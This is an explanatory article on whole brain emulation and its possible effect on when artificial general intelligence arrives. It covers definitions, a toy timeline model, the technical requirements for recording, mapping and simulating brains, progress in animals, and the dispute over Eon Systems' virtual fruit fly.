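# Brain emulation and the arrival of artificial general intelligence

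## How brain emulation could change when AGI arrives

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology in which researchers would scan a particular brain, build a software model of its wiring and dynamics, and run the model on a computer. A successful emulation of a human brain would be one kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. Most present work towards AGI instead relies on scaling, in which developers improve machine learning systems by adding computing power, data and training, and by steadily refining known methods. The two lines of work share tools and ideas, so progress in emulation research may change when AGI arrives even if no one ever finishes an emulation. Some writers expect this research to bring AGI sooner, while others hope to use it to delay AGI.

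### Terms and borderline cases

Forecasters do not agree on what AGI means. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, sets out eight definitions and mostly uses one about performing most economically valuable work at or above human level. Forecasts depend heavily on the wording. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The review also separates the first existence of a capability, perhaps inside one laboratory, from its wide deployment and its effects on society. Only the first of these determines when AGI arrives. With emulation the stages could be far apart, since a single emulated person running slowly on a very expensive computer would show that the capability exists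 long before anyone could hire a million of them.

The standard account of emulation comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their usage, a simulation mimics outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causal dynamics that lead to them. Suppose a brain with state x receives inputs I, updates its state by x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A program simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if its own update rule is also f, up to a relabelling of the states. The strict definition is too demanding because even three neurons can behave chaotically, so a copy would soon drift away from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring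 only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the distinction and adds that a "whole" brain emulation must include at least 90% of the neurons in the target brain.

An AGI does not require a perfect copy of a person. Sandberg and Bostrom describe several levels of success in emulation. A "species generic" emulation has the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity but is nobody in particular. An "individual" emulation keeps most of the memories and skills of one brain, and a "social role-fit" emulation can do all the tasks of some normally human job. This ability to do a job links emulation to AGI. In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, the interviewer defines emulation by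 this ability in order to set aside consciousness and personal identity, which don't determine whether a machine can do the work. One emulated accountant would still fall short of AGI, but an emulation that could retrain as people do, or a set of emulations from different trades, would come close.

A partial emulation is a model of some parts or mechanisms of a brain, rather than a whole working mind, or the knowledge needed to build such a model. Sandberg and Bostrom use the phrase for subsystems and small volumes of brain. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses it more broadly, to include even a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron. Brain-inspired AI, which the older literature calls neuromorphic AI, borrows algorithms or architecture from the brain without copying any individual's brain. Eth (2017),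 in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, treats it as a separate route to AGI, alongside emulation and AI that programmers design from the ground up. It requires more conceptual understanding of the brain than emulation does, but less detail and presumably less hardware.

Some real systems are hard to classify as either neuromorphic AGI or emulation. Researchers are preparing a simulation of the human cerebral cortex on the supercomputer JUPITER and, according to Futurism's *Computer Brain*, have already shown that a network of spiking model neurons can run there at the cortex's full size, 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. The simulation has no particular brain whose dynamics it could match, so its size alone does not make it an emulation. Eth places a generic simulated brain between neuromorphic AGI and emulation. The JUPITER simulation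 fits best under partial emulation. If a generic cortex learned to do human work, AGI would still have arrived by a brain-based route, even without a copy of a particular brain.

The phrase "digital twin" is similarly ambiguous. In The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick reserves it for a model of one specific person that stays connected to that person's brain through data. Stanford University's new project uses the term more loosely. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team intends to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Much of that imaging is functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen and flow. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that it cannot resolve single neurons or spikes. A model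 could predict such scans very well and still be only a simulation.

Language models learn from what people write, but on a strict definition of emulation they are only simulations, and progress on them counts as progress in scaling. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a model trained on one person's diary. It could imitate the author's style and opinions, but a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of its author's brain. If someone asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* calls language models "a kind of low-fidelity emulation of what people already know", and distinguishes this from the ability to work out something new. That description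 is fair if "emulation" is used loosely.

The type of hardware does not determine the classification either. A neuromorphic chip has circuits that imitate neurons, but running an ordinary neural network on it is still machine learning, and any saving in the cost of computing helps scaling. Sandberg and Bostrom allow a brain emulator to include dedicated hardware, as long as the whole system reproduces the brain's dynamics.

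### What it means to shorten a timeline

An AGI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AGI arrives. People often summarize it by its median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Saying that brain research shortens the timeline means comparing two worlds that are alike except that one has the extra research. If T₀ is the arrival date without that research and T₁ the date with it, the shortening is the expected value of T₀ − T₁. Nobody can observe both worlds, so any figure for the shortening has to come from a model.

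*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a LessWrong essay, considers how spending a further $100 million on emulation before AGI would change when AGI arrives. This question is much narrower than what neuroscience as a whole has done for AI, and it is the one a funder faces. Work that others would have paid for anyway doesn't count toward the effect, because it would happen with or without the extra money.

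Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can change even if the arrival date does not. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast on the public forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and that the median among surveyed AI researchers moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. AGI itself is unlikely to have come thirteen years closer in one year. Some of the shift may reflect real events, such as new investment, but much of it is presumably people learning more about a date that had not changed. Brain research can shift forecasts in the same way. If neuroscientists found that the brain does far less computing than people had thought, forecasters who compare computers with brains would predict earlier dates, but AGI would be no closer unless developers read the new forecasts and spent more.

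### Four effects

Brain emulation could directly change when AGI arrives if an emulation were itself the first AGI. This would require emulating a whole working mind, or something near it, before machine learning produces AGI.

Emulation research could also hasten AGI through spillover, even if emulation doesn't arrive first, because developers of other AI could use knowledge or tools it produces along the way. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected efforts at emulation to spill over into neuromorphic AI before they yielded even a "distorted human-ish mind". *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists both the direct effect and spillover among its reasons for doubt about speeding up the technology. On the direct effect, it argues that emulation is a form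 of transformative AI (AI that changes the economy or society on a very large scale), so research that hastens emulation hastens transformative AI. This argument is incomplete, because bringing emulation forward brings the first AGI forward only if emulation ends up ahead of every other route.

Forecasters also use the brain as a benchmark. Several influential models estimate when computers will match the brain's computing capacity, so new knowledge about the brain can change their forecasts without changing when AGI arrives.

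Brain emulation could also delay AGI, whereas the direct effect and spillover would bring it forward. People who think emulated humans would be safer than other AI have a reason to hold the other AI back until emulations are ready. Emulations might also help with the delay, as Eth suggests they could prove better than biological humans at coordinating to prevent an unsafe AGI. A human emulation that can do the work is itself an AGI, so such a plan would delay only the other kinds. But if machine learning would otherwise have produced the first AGI, the first AGI of any kind would also come later.

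### The earlier of two dates

A simple calculation illustrates the direct effect. It assumes that machine learning and emulation are the only two routes to AGI, so AGI arrives when the first of them succeeds. It also assumes that each route has a fixed chance of success every year and that neither affects the other. The numbers are not forecasts.

Let p be the chance that machine learning produces AGI in a given year, and q the chance that emulation does. If AGI has not yet arrived, its chance of arriving that year by either route is h = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), and the expected wait is 1/h years. Suppose p = 20% and q = 0.5%. A low q seems reasonable for the near term. Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 emulation report, judges in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that a human brain running on a computer is likely in the next few decades but not in the next few years. Then h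 = 1 − 0.8 × 0.995 = 0.204, and the expected wait is about 4.9 years. If extra research doubles emulation's chance to 1%, h rises to 0.208 and the wait falls by about a month, to about 4.8 years.

With machine learning at only 1% a year, the same doubling cuts the expected wait from about 67 years to about 50.

| Machine learning's yearly chance | Expected wait, emulation at 0.5% | Expected wait, emulation at 1% | Saved by the doubling | Chance that emulation comes first, at 0.5% |
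|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.9 years | 4.8 years | about 1 month | 2% |
| 5% | 18.3 years | 16.8 years | about 1.5 years | 9% |
| 1% | 66.9 years | 50.3 years | about 17 years | 33% |

The rows assume the same emulation research and differ only in how quickly machine learning reaches AGI. When machine learning is fast, emulation almost never comes first, so making it more likely has little effect on when AGI arrives. The time saved grows roughly with the square of the expected wait. From the top row to the bottom, the wait becomes about 14 times longer and the time saved more than 170 times larger.

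A fixed yearly chance overstates the direct effect in the fast case, because emulation is unlikely to succeed in the next few years. If its chance is instead zero for twenty years and then 0.5% a year, or 1% with the extra research, the time saved in the fast case falls from a month to about ten hours. This is because, when machine learning has a 20% chance of producing AGI each year, there is only about a 1% chance that AGI has not arrived within those twenty years. When machine learning's chance is 1% a year, doubling emulation's chance still saves more than 13 years.

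Someone who is unsure how fast machine learning will progress can weight the rows by probability, but the apparent effect of emulation research then depends on whether they use the mean or the median. With 90% on the top row and 10% on the bottom one, the doubling brings the mean date forward by about 1.7 years, nearly all of it from the slow scenario, while the median stays in the fourth year with or without the extra research. Two people could therefore calculate correctly and still disagree about whether emulation research shortens the timeline.

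The weakest assumption is that the two routes are independent. Eth lists computing hardware among the main requirements of all three of his routes, and argues that AI research helps neuroscience too. Brain mapping provides good evidence for this. Zanichelli and colleagues report that AI tracing and faster microscopes have cut the cost of reconstructing a neuron from an estimated $16,500 in the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Graphics processors, the same kind of chip that trains AI, can each simulate an insect-sized nervous system. If chips and AI methods stall, emulation is therefore likely to be slow as well. If emulation's chance in the bottom row were 0.1% a year instead of 0.5%, doubling it would save about 7.5 years. However, a long stall in machine learning might free some of the money now spent on AI, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*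 allows that spending on the scale of today's AI budgets would bring emulation meaningfully closer.

Assuming independence also leaves out spillover, since p stays fixed while q rises. This omission is serious in the fast case. If emulation research raised machine learning's yearly chance from 20% to 20.4%, that would save the same month as doubling the chance of emulation itself.

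## What emulating a human brain requires

Emulating a human brain requires recording how its neurons behave, mapping how they connect, and building a model that reproduces the brain's activity on a computer. All three have advanced a great deal since Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report, but unevenly. Supercomputers can already run networks with as many model neurons as a human brain has, about 86 billion, but the largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped down to single connections is about a millionth of the whole.

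### Recording activity

A neuron signals by firing brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which influence other neurons across junctions called synapses. A wiring map shows where the synapses are, but not how strongly each one acts or how each neuron responds to its inputs. Recordings from a living brain help fill this gap. Modellers use some of the recordings to set the unknown values in a model and hold back the rest to test whether the model fires as the brain did.

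Recording individual neurons in mammals requires direct access to the brain. Electrodes detect spikes with millisecond precision, but from a few thousand neurons at most. Calcium imaging covers far more neurons. Researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when calcium flows into them after a spike, then film them through a microscope. In mice, this has captured about a million neurons at once, over 1% of the brain, but at two frames a second, which is too slow to separate the spikes. Voltage imaging detects the electrical signal itself and is fast enough to separate spikes, but in mice it reaches only a few hundred neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues found no case of anyone recording more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with every spike resolved.

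Human recordings are much sparser, since researchers can't alter the genes in a patient's neurons just to film them. During brain surgery, they can insert a fine probe that records about 100 neurons for 10 to 20 minutes. Functional MRI covers the whole brain, but each cubic millimetre of a scan averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons, and the blood signal it measures takes about ten seconds to rise and fall. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain individually will never be feasible.

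If they are right, a human emulation will have to infer how most of its neurons behave from their structure, using rules that researchers learn in smaller animals. Nobody has such rules yet, and results from the roundworm *C. elegans* suggest that researchers won't be able to derive them from wiring alone. One team used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those predicted by the wiring map, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance from any synapse.

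Stanford University's digital twin team is more hopeful about what scans can reveal. Over the next five years, it plans to use a powerful type of functional MRI with millimetre resolution, and magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes that a model forced to match both kinds of data, as well as people's behaviour, will reach a resolution "rivaling what would be possible with invasive recordings". The Transmitter reports that private donors are funding the work and that Stanford would not disclose the amount.

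The planned 14,000 hours of scanning come to about 140 hours per participant, which is a lot for this kind of data. But more scanning alone can't recover the detail lost to averaging, because many different patterns of firing within a cubic millimetre can produce the same signal. The model may be useful in medicine, but the project will not collect the wiring data or single-neuron recordings that an emulation needs.

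### Mapping the wiring

Researchers can map a brain's synapses only after death. Nearly every existing connectome, or map of a nervous system's neurons and connections, comes from electron microscopy. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, remove it, and cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope images each section in enough detail to show single synapses. Software aligns the images into a three-dimensional block and traces each neuron from one section to the next.

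Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead. Researchers infuse it with a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue's molecules apart, so a light microscope can show details that were previously too small. A recent version, LICONN, expands mouse brain tissue about 16-fold in each direction, which gives an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres. Fluorescent antibodies can also mark particular proteins in the expanded tissue, including the receptors that help determine how a synapse behaves. Electron microscopy shows shapes well but very little of this chemistry.

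Both methods destroy the brain, and no known scanner could replace them in a living person. The best functional MRI has a resolution of around half a millimetre, which is tens of thousands of times too coarse for synapses, and light scatters too much to show single cells more than a millimetre or so deep. Because the brain is destroyed, the team can't scan it again if it later discovers a mistake, such as having failed to label an important protein.

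Tracing has been the most expensive step. The software may wrongly join two thin branches where they touch, or lose one of them, so people have to check its work, a task called proofreading. In the fruit fly, the human labour per neuron fell from about 11 hours in a 2018 trial to 19 minutes in FlyWire, which produced the first complete map of an adult fly's brain. Human tissue is harder to proofread. In a cubic millimetre of cortex surgically removed from an epilepsy patient, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron, and the first release contained 104 fully checked cells out of about 16,000. At that speed, proofreading 86 billion neurons would take roughly 150 million person-years.

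Proofreading also explains most of the gap between two estimates for the mouse, whose brain has about 70 million neurons. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million, proofreading it would cost $7–21 billion, and the work would take up to 17 years. Maximilian Schons, writing in Asimov Press, now thinks about $100 million and five years would be enough. His estimate relies on expansion microscopy and two newer tools. The nonprofit E11 Bio has developed protein "barcodes" that give neurons distinct colours, which lets software match broken pieces of the same cell. Google's PATHFINDER, an AI tool for tracing neurons, can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour.

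Schons's figure works out to about $1.40 per neuron, against roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Schons's figure is a projection for a combination of methods that nobody has yet run at this scale. E11 Bio's demonstration covered about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, or one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain. At PATHFINDER's speed, a whole mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours, which is affordable if the hours are computer time. If a person has to work with the tool for all those hours, $100 million would pay about $13 an hour and leave nothing for the imaging.

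A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that scanning one within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel. LICONN, which uses expansion microscopy, took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, so a single microscope would need almost 900,000 years for a human brain. Another expansion system, ExA-SPIM, records data about 56 times faster, but its images are too coarse for tracing every neuron. If engineers could build a microscope with ExA-SPIM's speed and LICONN's sharpness, it would need about 16,000 years. Finishing in one year would therefore take about 16,000 of these microscopes, which would cost about $3–4 billion at ExA-SPIM's price of $175,000 to $250,000 each. Staff, chemicals and storage for the 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of raw data (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes) would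 add to that cost.

### Building a model that runs

The third task is to turn these data into equations that a computer can step through in time. One of the simplest models of a neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which follows a single voltage V:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R·I(t)

Here I(t) is the current arriving from other neurons, R is the cell's electrical resistance, V₀ is its resting voltage and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. When V reaches a threshold, the model neuron fires a spike and V resets. More detailed models, based on work by Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley in the 1950s, also track the channels that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane, and may divide the neuron into several compartments. Scientists have checked such equations against recordings for decades, and they describe a neuron's fast electrical behaviour fairly well. Researchers don't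 yet know how much of this detail a whole-brain emulation needs.

The choice matters a great deal for computing costs. The more detailed of two human-scale models that Zanichelli and colleagues consider has five compartments per neuron, and synapses that briefly strengthen or weaken as spikes pass through them. The computer updates everything 10,000 times for each second of brain time. Each neuron then needs about 3.45 million FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second) and each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses about 80,000. The total for running in real time is:

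(8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.45 × 10⁶) + (1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10⁴) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

Synapses account for about 98% of this. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s on this kind of calculation, so the arithmetic alone would require about 209,000 of them. A program that only had to think like a person, without copying the biology, might need far less computation.

Most of those operations are wasted. A typical neuron fires only about once a second, so in nearly all of the 10,000 updates nothing arrives at a given synapse. An event-driven simulation leaves a synapse alone until a spike reaches it. Between spikes, the synapse's variables decay towards their resting values, and a formula such as s(t) = s(t₀)·e^(−(t−t₀)/τ) gives their current value in one step. Each spike takes about 100 operations, so a synapse that receives one spike a second needs 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000.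 The reduction in compute for the whole simulation is smaller, about 10 to 50 times, because the neurons' voltages still need constant updating. The exact figure depends on how often neurons fire and how long the chips take to pass spikes to each other.

After that, memory limits the simulation more than arithmetic does. The computer must store the state of every synapse, including the idle ones. If the model also includes long-term learning, this takes about 20 bytes per synapse, or 3.5 million gigabytes in all. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model would fill about 40,000 of them. Leaving out the weakest synapses might reduce this to about 10,000, but nobody has shown that a brain model still works properly without them. The estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 chips is therefore rough, but AI companies already run single clusters larger than that.

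A team at Fudan University in China has run a simpler model at full human scale. It had 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, and at its slowest took about two minutes to simulate one second. Because there is no human connectome, the researchers estimated the connections from brain scans, including an MRI scan of one of them. They gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, which Schons estimates is five to ten times too few. The model's output correlated with that person's brain scans at about 0.75 across the cortex, but the researchers had tuned the model to match those scans, and a network with quite different wiring might have matched them too. The run is good evidence that computers can handle a model the size of a human brain, but little evidence about whether anyone could fill such a model with the right contents.

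### Plasticity and frozen models

Brains change as they work. Synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and neurons grow and lose connections over days and weeks. These changes, together called plasticity, are how a brain learns and remembers. Modellers understand them much less well than they understand spikes.

Simple rules for plasticity exist. Under one of them, a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens when the order is reversed. Such rules reproduce the results of particular laboratory experiments, but nobody knows whether they hold for the irregular activity of a brain in everyday life. Long-term changes also depend on the genes active in a cell, the proteins it makes, hormones, and sleep, all of which a rule based only on spike timing leaves out.

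Finding better rules would require measurements that are hard to make. Ideally, researchers would watch the same synapses in a working brain for days, at a resolution that shows their molecules. But the imaging methods that come close to this resolution work only on dead tissue, so they give one picture per brain. Researchers could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in a known way, preserve them at different moments and examine their chemistry. But neurons in a dish may not behave as they would in a brain, and they take one to three months to mature. Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough. At roughly $100 each, a million would cost $100 million and a hundred million $10 billion.

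Many brain models avoid the problem by keeping their synapses fixed, apart from brief changes that fade within seconds. If everything else in such a model were right, it could probably see, speak and answer questions for a short while, using skills and memories that the scan had captured. It could hold a thought for as long as its neurons' activity sustained it. But it would form no lasting memories, so it could not learn a new job or remember the morning's instructions in the afternoon.

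An operator could get some work out of a frozen emulation by restarting it from the same moment for every task, much as a language model starts each conversation with the same weights. This might suit tasks that take a few minutes. On longer tasks, a language model can reread a long written record of its current task, but a frozen emulation would have only a brief working memory and whatever notes it had time to reread, so it would fall short of AGI.

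Small errors in modeling plasticity might also cause trouble. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, can impair the formation of new memories in people who can still hold a conversation. By contrast, some patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue continue to think and speak. This suggests that the brain's fast dynamics tolerate a lot of damage, while learning is sensitive to small chemical changes. An emulation with faulty plasticity could therefore pass a short interview, then drift into confusion or a different personality over days or weeks.

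### Progress in animals

Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed work on worms, zebrafish, flies, mice and humans up to September 2025. They rated existing models on ten features, such as realistic wiring, learning and a simulated body, and no model scored highly on all of them.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Single neurons recorded at once | A leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | Complete, from several individuals | about 150 | 136 detailed neurons in a simulated body |
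| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | 70,000 to 80,000, about once a second | About 3,000 neurons that control the eyes |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Parts of the brain | Nearly the whole brain, with simple neurons |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | about 1 million | About 230,000 neurons of the visual cortex |
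| Human | about 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, a millionth of the brain | about 100 | 86 billion simple neurons with estimated wiring |

Scientists have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm's nervous system since 1986, but nobody has emulated the worm. The most advanced attempt, BAAIWorm (2024), places 136 neurons in a simulated body with 96 muscles, and the body zigzags towards an attractive chemical as a real worm does. The modellers could check only five of the neurons against direct electrical measurements. The wiring diagram does not give the strengths of the synapses, so they tuned these until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The model covers one behaviour, while real worms also learn to avoid smells that they associate with harm.

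The best evidence that wiring can predict behaviour comes from the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model from the connectome of an adult fly's brain, with more than 127,000 integrate-and-fire neurons. They guessed from images of the synapses which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. They fitted only one number, the strength of a synapse, and used the same value throughout the model. When they activated sugar-sensing neurons in the model, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. They compared 164 predictions from the model with experiments on living flies, some of which involved switching particular neurons on or off, and 91% were correct.

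This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number. But most of the tests concerned feeding and grooming, which are controlled by short, well-studied circuits that lead from a sensation to a movement. The model's neurons, unlike a living fly's, are silent until stimulated, and its synapses never change.

Larval zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can film most of the brain at once. One dataset, ZAPBench, records the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish for two hours, and the team has also imaged the same fish's brain to map its wiring, or connectome. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected the connectome in about a year. With both from one vertebrate, researchers could directly test how well structure predicts activity. So far, machine learning models trained only on the recordings have predicted activity in the next moment much better than activity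 further ahead. Training them on two other fish first did not help.

Models of the mouse brain still cover only parts of it. The Allen Institute in Seattle has modelled part of the visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones, and two current projects each aim to map up to 10 cubic millimetres, about 2% of the brain. Unlike in smaller brains, recording every neuron's activity is unrealistic in mice, because most of their neurons lie too deep for a microscope to see. A mouse emulation would therefore be the first real test of working out what neurons do from their structure and chemistry, which a human emulation would also require.

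### Eon Systems' embodied fly

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company described the fly as a complete brain emulation connected to a virtual body. Posts on social media went further and said Eon had "uploaded" a fly.

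Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The project combined models that other groups had already published. Shiu, who is on Eon's team and co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation, contributed the brain model described above. Its pattern of connections comes from a real fly, and so does the shape of the body, which other researchers built from an X-ray scan.

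Eon added the links between brain and body. A living fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, and Eon used only a few of them as controls. One neuron type sets forward speed, two others steer, and another triggers feeding. The team chose by hand how strongly each affected the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate the movements of real flies, then turned these commands into steps. The simulation also included a model of the fly's visual system, but Eon calls its contribution "decorative" because it hardly affected the simulated fly's behavior. Learning, hunger and hormones were largely missing.

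The Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the brain model merely switched on routines that the body model already contained. A body that can balance and walk on its own will turn almost any signal into plausible movement, and in such a simple environment there may have been only one sensible thing to do at each moment. The foundation also points out that the glowing brain beside the fly in the video displayed activity from the visual model, which hardly influenced behaviour. One of Eon's own advisers, Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation, also objected. In comments quoted in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, he recalls advising the company not to say it had uploaded a fly without very good evidence.

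In *The digital sphinx*, neuroscientists at the University of Washington made a similar point by connecting the wiring of a roundworm, which has no legs, to the simulated body of a fly. They trained artificial neural networks to translate between the two, and the fly walked. The experiment does not reproduce Eon's method, because Eon set its links by hand instead of training them, but it shows that a realistic walk is no evidence of a realistic brain. The study also has gaps. One reviewer asked the team to replace the worm's wiring with a random or shuffled network to test whether the worm's brain had contributed anything.

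The same test would be useful for Eon's fly, but Eon's account doesn't include it. If the fly behaved just as well with shuffled connections, the wiring would have contributed little. The signals that made it groom and feed did pass through a copy of a fly's wiring, and Shiu's earlier work gives some reason to think this wiring matters. The embodied fly is best described as a partial emulation with a largely separate body, and most of the evidence that its brain model is accurate dates from 2024.

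### What limits the pace

The argument over Eon's fly was hard to settle partly because the field has no agreed test for a successful emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues want models to predict both how an animal normally behaves and what happens when researchers disturb particular neurons. Researchers also haven't agreed on what a model must contain. Besides neurons and synapses, it may need hormones, the direct electrical links between some neurons, and glia, the brain's other main type of cell. Teams therefore risk having to start again if they scan too little, or never finishing if they try to capture everything.

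One proposal is to record the activity of worms, fish and flies, and then map the wiring and chemistry of the same individuals. Models of these animals could show which details matter, and researchers could apply the lessons to mice before attempting a human. The steps depend on one another, so extra money can't make them all happen at once. AI will probably keep making it faster to trace the wiring, but technicians still have to preserve, slice, stain and image the tissue, and young neurons still need months to mature.

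Money and people are scarce too. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a full mouse programme would cost between $100 million and a few billion dollars, but spending specifically on emulation is probably only tens of millions of dollars a year. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health started a five-year, $150 million programme to develop tools for mapping brain connections, but a change in its priorities in early 2025 appears to have disrupted one of the largest projects, a $33 million effort on the mouse hippocampus. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and the total is probably no more than 5,000 even with related work in neuroscience, hardware and software included.

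## The argument that emulation could come first

Before deep learning came to dominate AI research, several writers thought that brain emulation could produce the first AGI. They reasoned that copying a working brain takes less understanding than designing a mind, and that the tools for copying one were improving at measurable rates. AI software, by contrast, seemed to be improving slowly, and nobody knew how much more progress AGI would require.

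Sandberg and Bostrom set out much of this case in 2008, and Bostrom returned to it in *Superintelligence* (2014). The economist Robin Hanson had made a version of it in 1994, and in *The Age of Em* (2016) he described an economy of emulated people, or "ems". The three men did not reach their views independently. Hanson attended the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to the 2008 report, as did Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who later came to doubt part of the argument.

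*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to Bostrom's book, describes a survey that asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. None of the respondents from the 100 most cited authors in AI chose emulation, while 46% of those who had attended conferences on AGI did.

### Copying without understanding

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposes that computers reach the power of the human brain before anyone knows how to program them with human-level intelligence. By then, neuroscientists might be able to predict how a synapse or a cell responds to its neighbours without knowing how the whole brain is organised. If they could also scan a whole brain at that level of detail, they could run a working copy of it anyway.

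Hanson compares this to moving an old program to a new computer. One option is to study what the program does and write a new one that does the same, which is how he sees ordinary AI research. The other, as he explains in a talk on *The Age of Em*, is to write an emulator that makes the new computer behave like the old one. The old program then runs unchanged, and nobody has to understand how it works. Hanson thought the scans, cell models and computers needed to do this for a brain could plausibly be ready within about a century.

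Sandberg and Bostrom make the same point in more technical terms. An emulator needs a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. It doesn't need an explanation of how the parts produce intelligence, and researchers could in principle know every part without having one. Bostrom said in The Conversation that emulation would need very sophisticated technologies "but no new deep theoretical breakthrough".

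If this is right, emulation could also arrive abruptly. One participant in the reading group compared it to stealing advanced technology from a locked building nearby, where years of progress in picking locks yield nothing until the door opens. Another replied that the choice between copying the brain and understanding it is not so stark, because researchers can copy some features and work out the principles behind others.

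Programmers can write an emulator for an old computer because engineers designed its processor and know exactly what each instruction does. Nobody understands neurons that precisely, which weakens the comparison with software. Hanson included this condition in his 1994 essay, writing that a programmer can port software without understanding it "if one understands the language it was written in".

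### Whether understanding has to come first

Koene, who coined the term "whole brain emulation", has said in an interview that he used to put more weight on the idea that scanning and good models of the parts would be enough. He now considers this a bit naive, because it assumes that researchers have collected the right data, turned them correctly into numbers for the model, and chosen the right kind of model, all of which needs testing. To check whether a model of the hippocampus (a region important for memory) works, researchers have to know a good deal about what a human hippocampus does. Koene still thinks they could emulate a particular person without fully understanding that person's brain, but they would need to understand human brains in general.

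In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes draws on Koene's remarks to argue that people working towards emulation would come to understand the brain's learning algorithms well enough to build brain-like AGI, and that somebody would presumably build it before an emulation was ready. He returns to the subject in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* and tentatively associates the opposite view with Hanson.

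Byrnes accepts that people can run something without understanding it. Anyone can run a program that factors large numbers without knowing how it works. But this is possible because engineers know exactly how computer chips behave. Neurons are far messier, and some of their important properties may be so subtle that nobody would measure them without a theory that gave a reason to. He therefore expects researchers to need an understanding of the brain's algorithms to make up for the gaps in their knowledge of its parts. He has guessed that emulation is something like 100 years away, but he would not rule out AGI built on brain-like algorithms within 20 or 30 years.

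A commenter suggested getting round the problem by recording a great deal of a person's brain activity and behaviour and training a neural network to predict what comes next. Byrnes doubted that the result would be an emulation. If the person never recalled some childhood memory during the recordings, the network could not learn it. Recording devices also have trouble reaching the deep regions that handle hunger, pain and other bodily signals, which he considers central to human motivation.

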